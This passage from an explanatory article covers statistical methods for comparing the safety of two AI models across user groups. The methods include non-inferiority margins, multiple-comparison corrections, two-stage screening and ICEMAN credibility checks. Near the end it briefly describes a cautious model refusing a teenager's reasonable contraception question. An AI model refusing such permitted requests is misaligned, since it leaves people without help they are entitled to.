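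Small groups make the second policy hard to satisfy even when the new model is fine. If both models have a true unsafe rate of 6% for teenagers and testers collect 200 conversations per model, the standard error is 2.4 points. With a 2-point margin, A passes only if it appears safer than B by at least 1.9 points, which happens 21% of the time. For 80% power, the testers need

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.02² ≈ 1,750 conversations per model

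The table compares the policies for 200 teenage conversations per model.

| Policy | Chance of approving A if its rate is 12% and B's is 6% | Chance of approving A if both rates are 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless proved worse | 32% | 95% |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for 22 groups | 77% | 99.8% |
| Approve only if proved no more than 2 points worse | 0.1% | 21% |

The second row shows that correcting for multiple comparisons can make an approval policy less safe. The correction reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm, so a harmful model is more likely to pass.

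The stricter policy needs no such correction when A has to pass the test in every group. If A is unacceptable for even one group, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and therefore of being approved, however many other groups there are. But an acceptable model has more chances to fail. With 80% power in each of 22 independent groups, its chance of passing every test is 0.8²², or less than 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,400 conversations per model in every group, or about 98,000 per model in total.

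(An operator who instead approves A separately for each group that passes is making up to 22 claims, and does need a correction if none of them may be wrong.)

The margin matters as much as the sample size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting it before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy comparisons, but recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Margins from medicine may be far too wide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes an 8-point margin in a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia. If B's unsafe rate is 6%, that margin would allow A's to be almost 14%.

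Proving that a result holds across a whole test does not prove that it holds for each part. *MemStrata* (2026) replaced the language model in a question-answering system and showed that the new model was at most 3 points less accurate than the old one over 500 questions. The new model scored 2.6 points higher on 269 questions and 3.5 points lower on the other 231. These figures do not establish a real difference between the two sets, but someone who cared only about the 231 questions could not rely on the overall result.

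### Screen many groups, then confirm a few

Testers can first screen all the groups with a lenient test, then collect new data only for the groups it flags. This avoids collecting huge samples for every group.

Suppose A is known to be safer for adults, and testers want to check whether it is less safe for any of 22 other groups. They collect 200 conversations per model in each group and flag the groups where the one-sided p-value is below 0.20. If A's rate is 12% for teenagers and B's is 6%, this screen flags teenagers 90% of the time. It also flags about four of the other 21 groups by chance if the models are tied there. If the testers then retest five groups at the 1% level, about 590 new conversations per model in each group give 90% power to detect the teenage reversal. The two stages together take roughly 7,400 conversations per model and find that reversal 81% of the time. A single-stage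 test with a Bonferroni correction would need about 13,400 for the same power.

The second stage needs new prompts and new users because a flagged group's first-stage results are partly luck. Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes (2013), in *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial*, simulated drug trials that failed overall but seemed to show a benefit in one subgroup. Relying on a single trial produced far too many false positives, particularly in small subgroups, and replication in a new trial strengthened the evidence. Because luck also inflates the first-stage difference, testers should instead base the second-stage sample size on the smallest reversal worth acting on.

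They should also oversample the small groups. If teenagers are 10% of users, finding 590 of them by random sampling would take 5,900 conversations.

The main drawback of the design is that the first stage can miss modest reversals. If A's rate for teenagers were 8%, the screen would miss that group about half the time. A more lenient threshold would help, but a more elaborate test might not. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes screening tests for whether a group's disadvantage exceeds a tolerance. With the paper's settings, the more powerful one gives a false alarm 12.6% of the time when the disadvantage exactly equals the tolerance, and detects a disadvantage two standard errors above it 74% of the time. By the paper's formulas, an ordinary one-sided test with the same false alarm rate would detect it 80% of the time. The new test is weaker because part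 of its statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which adds noise but no information about the disadvantage.

### How credible is a claimed reversal?

The credibility of a subgroup claim depends on much more than its p-value. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes ICEMAN, a checklist for clinical trials based on a survey of 150 publications and discussions among 15 experts. It has five core questions for a single trial, which the table adapts to AI models.

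| ICEMAN question | Version for two AI models |
|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the effect? | Before scoring, did the testers record which model would be less safe for which group? |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Did the same reversal appear with other prompts, or in closely related models? |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Does a test for reversal do so? |
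| Did they test only a few traits, or allow for the number? | How many pairs of models and groups did the testers search, and did they correct for it? |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Did they fix age bands, vulnerability levels and the threshold for "unsafe" in advance? |

On the third question, a p-value of 0.005 or less is strong evidence against chance under ICEMAN, and one above 0.01 is weak evidence. In the worked example, the answer therefore depends on the test. The ordinary interaction test gives a p-value of 0.0065, which would count in favour of the claim, but the Gail–Simon test gives 0.018, which would count against it.

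ICEMAN also has an optional question for other considerations. For AI models, the most important is whether the reversal survives a change of judge.

According to the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), one seriously unfavourable answer usually limits a claim to moderate overall credibility, which means a 50% to 75% chance of being true, and two limit it to low. The manual gives the example of a reversal in a trial of tranexamic acid for injured patients. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour, but seemed to raise them by 44% when patients received it after three hours. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, yet the manual rates the claim only moderate because the investigators had not expected harm and no earlier trial had shown a similar pattern.

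The reversal between Llama and Olmo described earlier would also rate as moderate. Its p-values on two sets of prompts meet ICEMAN's strictest threshold, and it remains significant after a correction for the number of pairs. But it was found by searching the results rather than predicted beforehand.

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary and that its ratings may never be validated, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. ICEMAN also addresses only claims that an effect differs between groups. For low-credibility claims, it recommends using the overall result for everyone. This default is sensible in medicine, where reversals are rare, but a poorly supported claim that model A is less safe for teenagers is not evidence that A is safe for them.

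### Should weaker evidence be enough for vulnerable users?

Demanding strong proof of harm puts small groups at a disadvantage because they have the least data. Weaker evidence can be enough if wrongly leaving a group with its current model is worse than wrongly moving it. If leaving teenagers with a less safe model is k times as bad as moving them unnecessarily, the operator should move them when the probability that model A is less safe for them exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k = 4, the threshold is 20%. In the earlier partial pooling example, the probability was 33% even under the assumption least favourable to a reversal, so the operator should act.

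Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, similarly consider it worse to wrongly certify that an algorithm treats a group fairly than to wrongly flag a problem. They therefore require their certificates to be correct for all groups at once with 95% confidence, but in one audit of 58 groups they allowed 10% of the flags to be false on average.

However, acting on a false subgroup difference can harm the people it was meant to protect. The first large trial of aspirin for patients with transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply) found a benefit in men but not in women. The ICEMAN manual reports that many doctors withheld aspirin from women with such conditions for years, until later studies failed to confirm the difference.

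An operator who acts on every unfavourable result will also move some groups to a worse model. Suppose model A's true unsafe rate is 4% and model B's is 6% in each of 22 groups. With 200 conversations per model in each group, A will look less safe than B in about four groups by chance, and moving those groups to B would raise their unsafe rate from 4% to 6%. Li and Brunskill warn that personalized rules can do worse in practice than a single choice for everyone, because learning the best option for each group takes much more data.

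Treating people differently by group has drawbacks even when the reversal is real. A teenager who asks a reasonable question about contraception may get a refusal because the operator assigns all teenagers to a more cautious model. If the operator infers age or health from how someone writes, it will apply stereotypes to people who don't fit them. If it asks instead, it has to collect and protect sensitive information that some people would rather not give.

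Using B for everyone would avoid these problems, but in the running example it would cause 12 more unsafe replies per 1,000 than using A for everyone. A better option is to let users choose a teenage mode that uses B, or let parents and schools choose it for them. A school can select B for all its pupils without anyone guessing or recording their ages.
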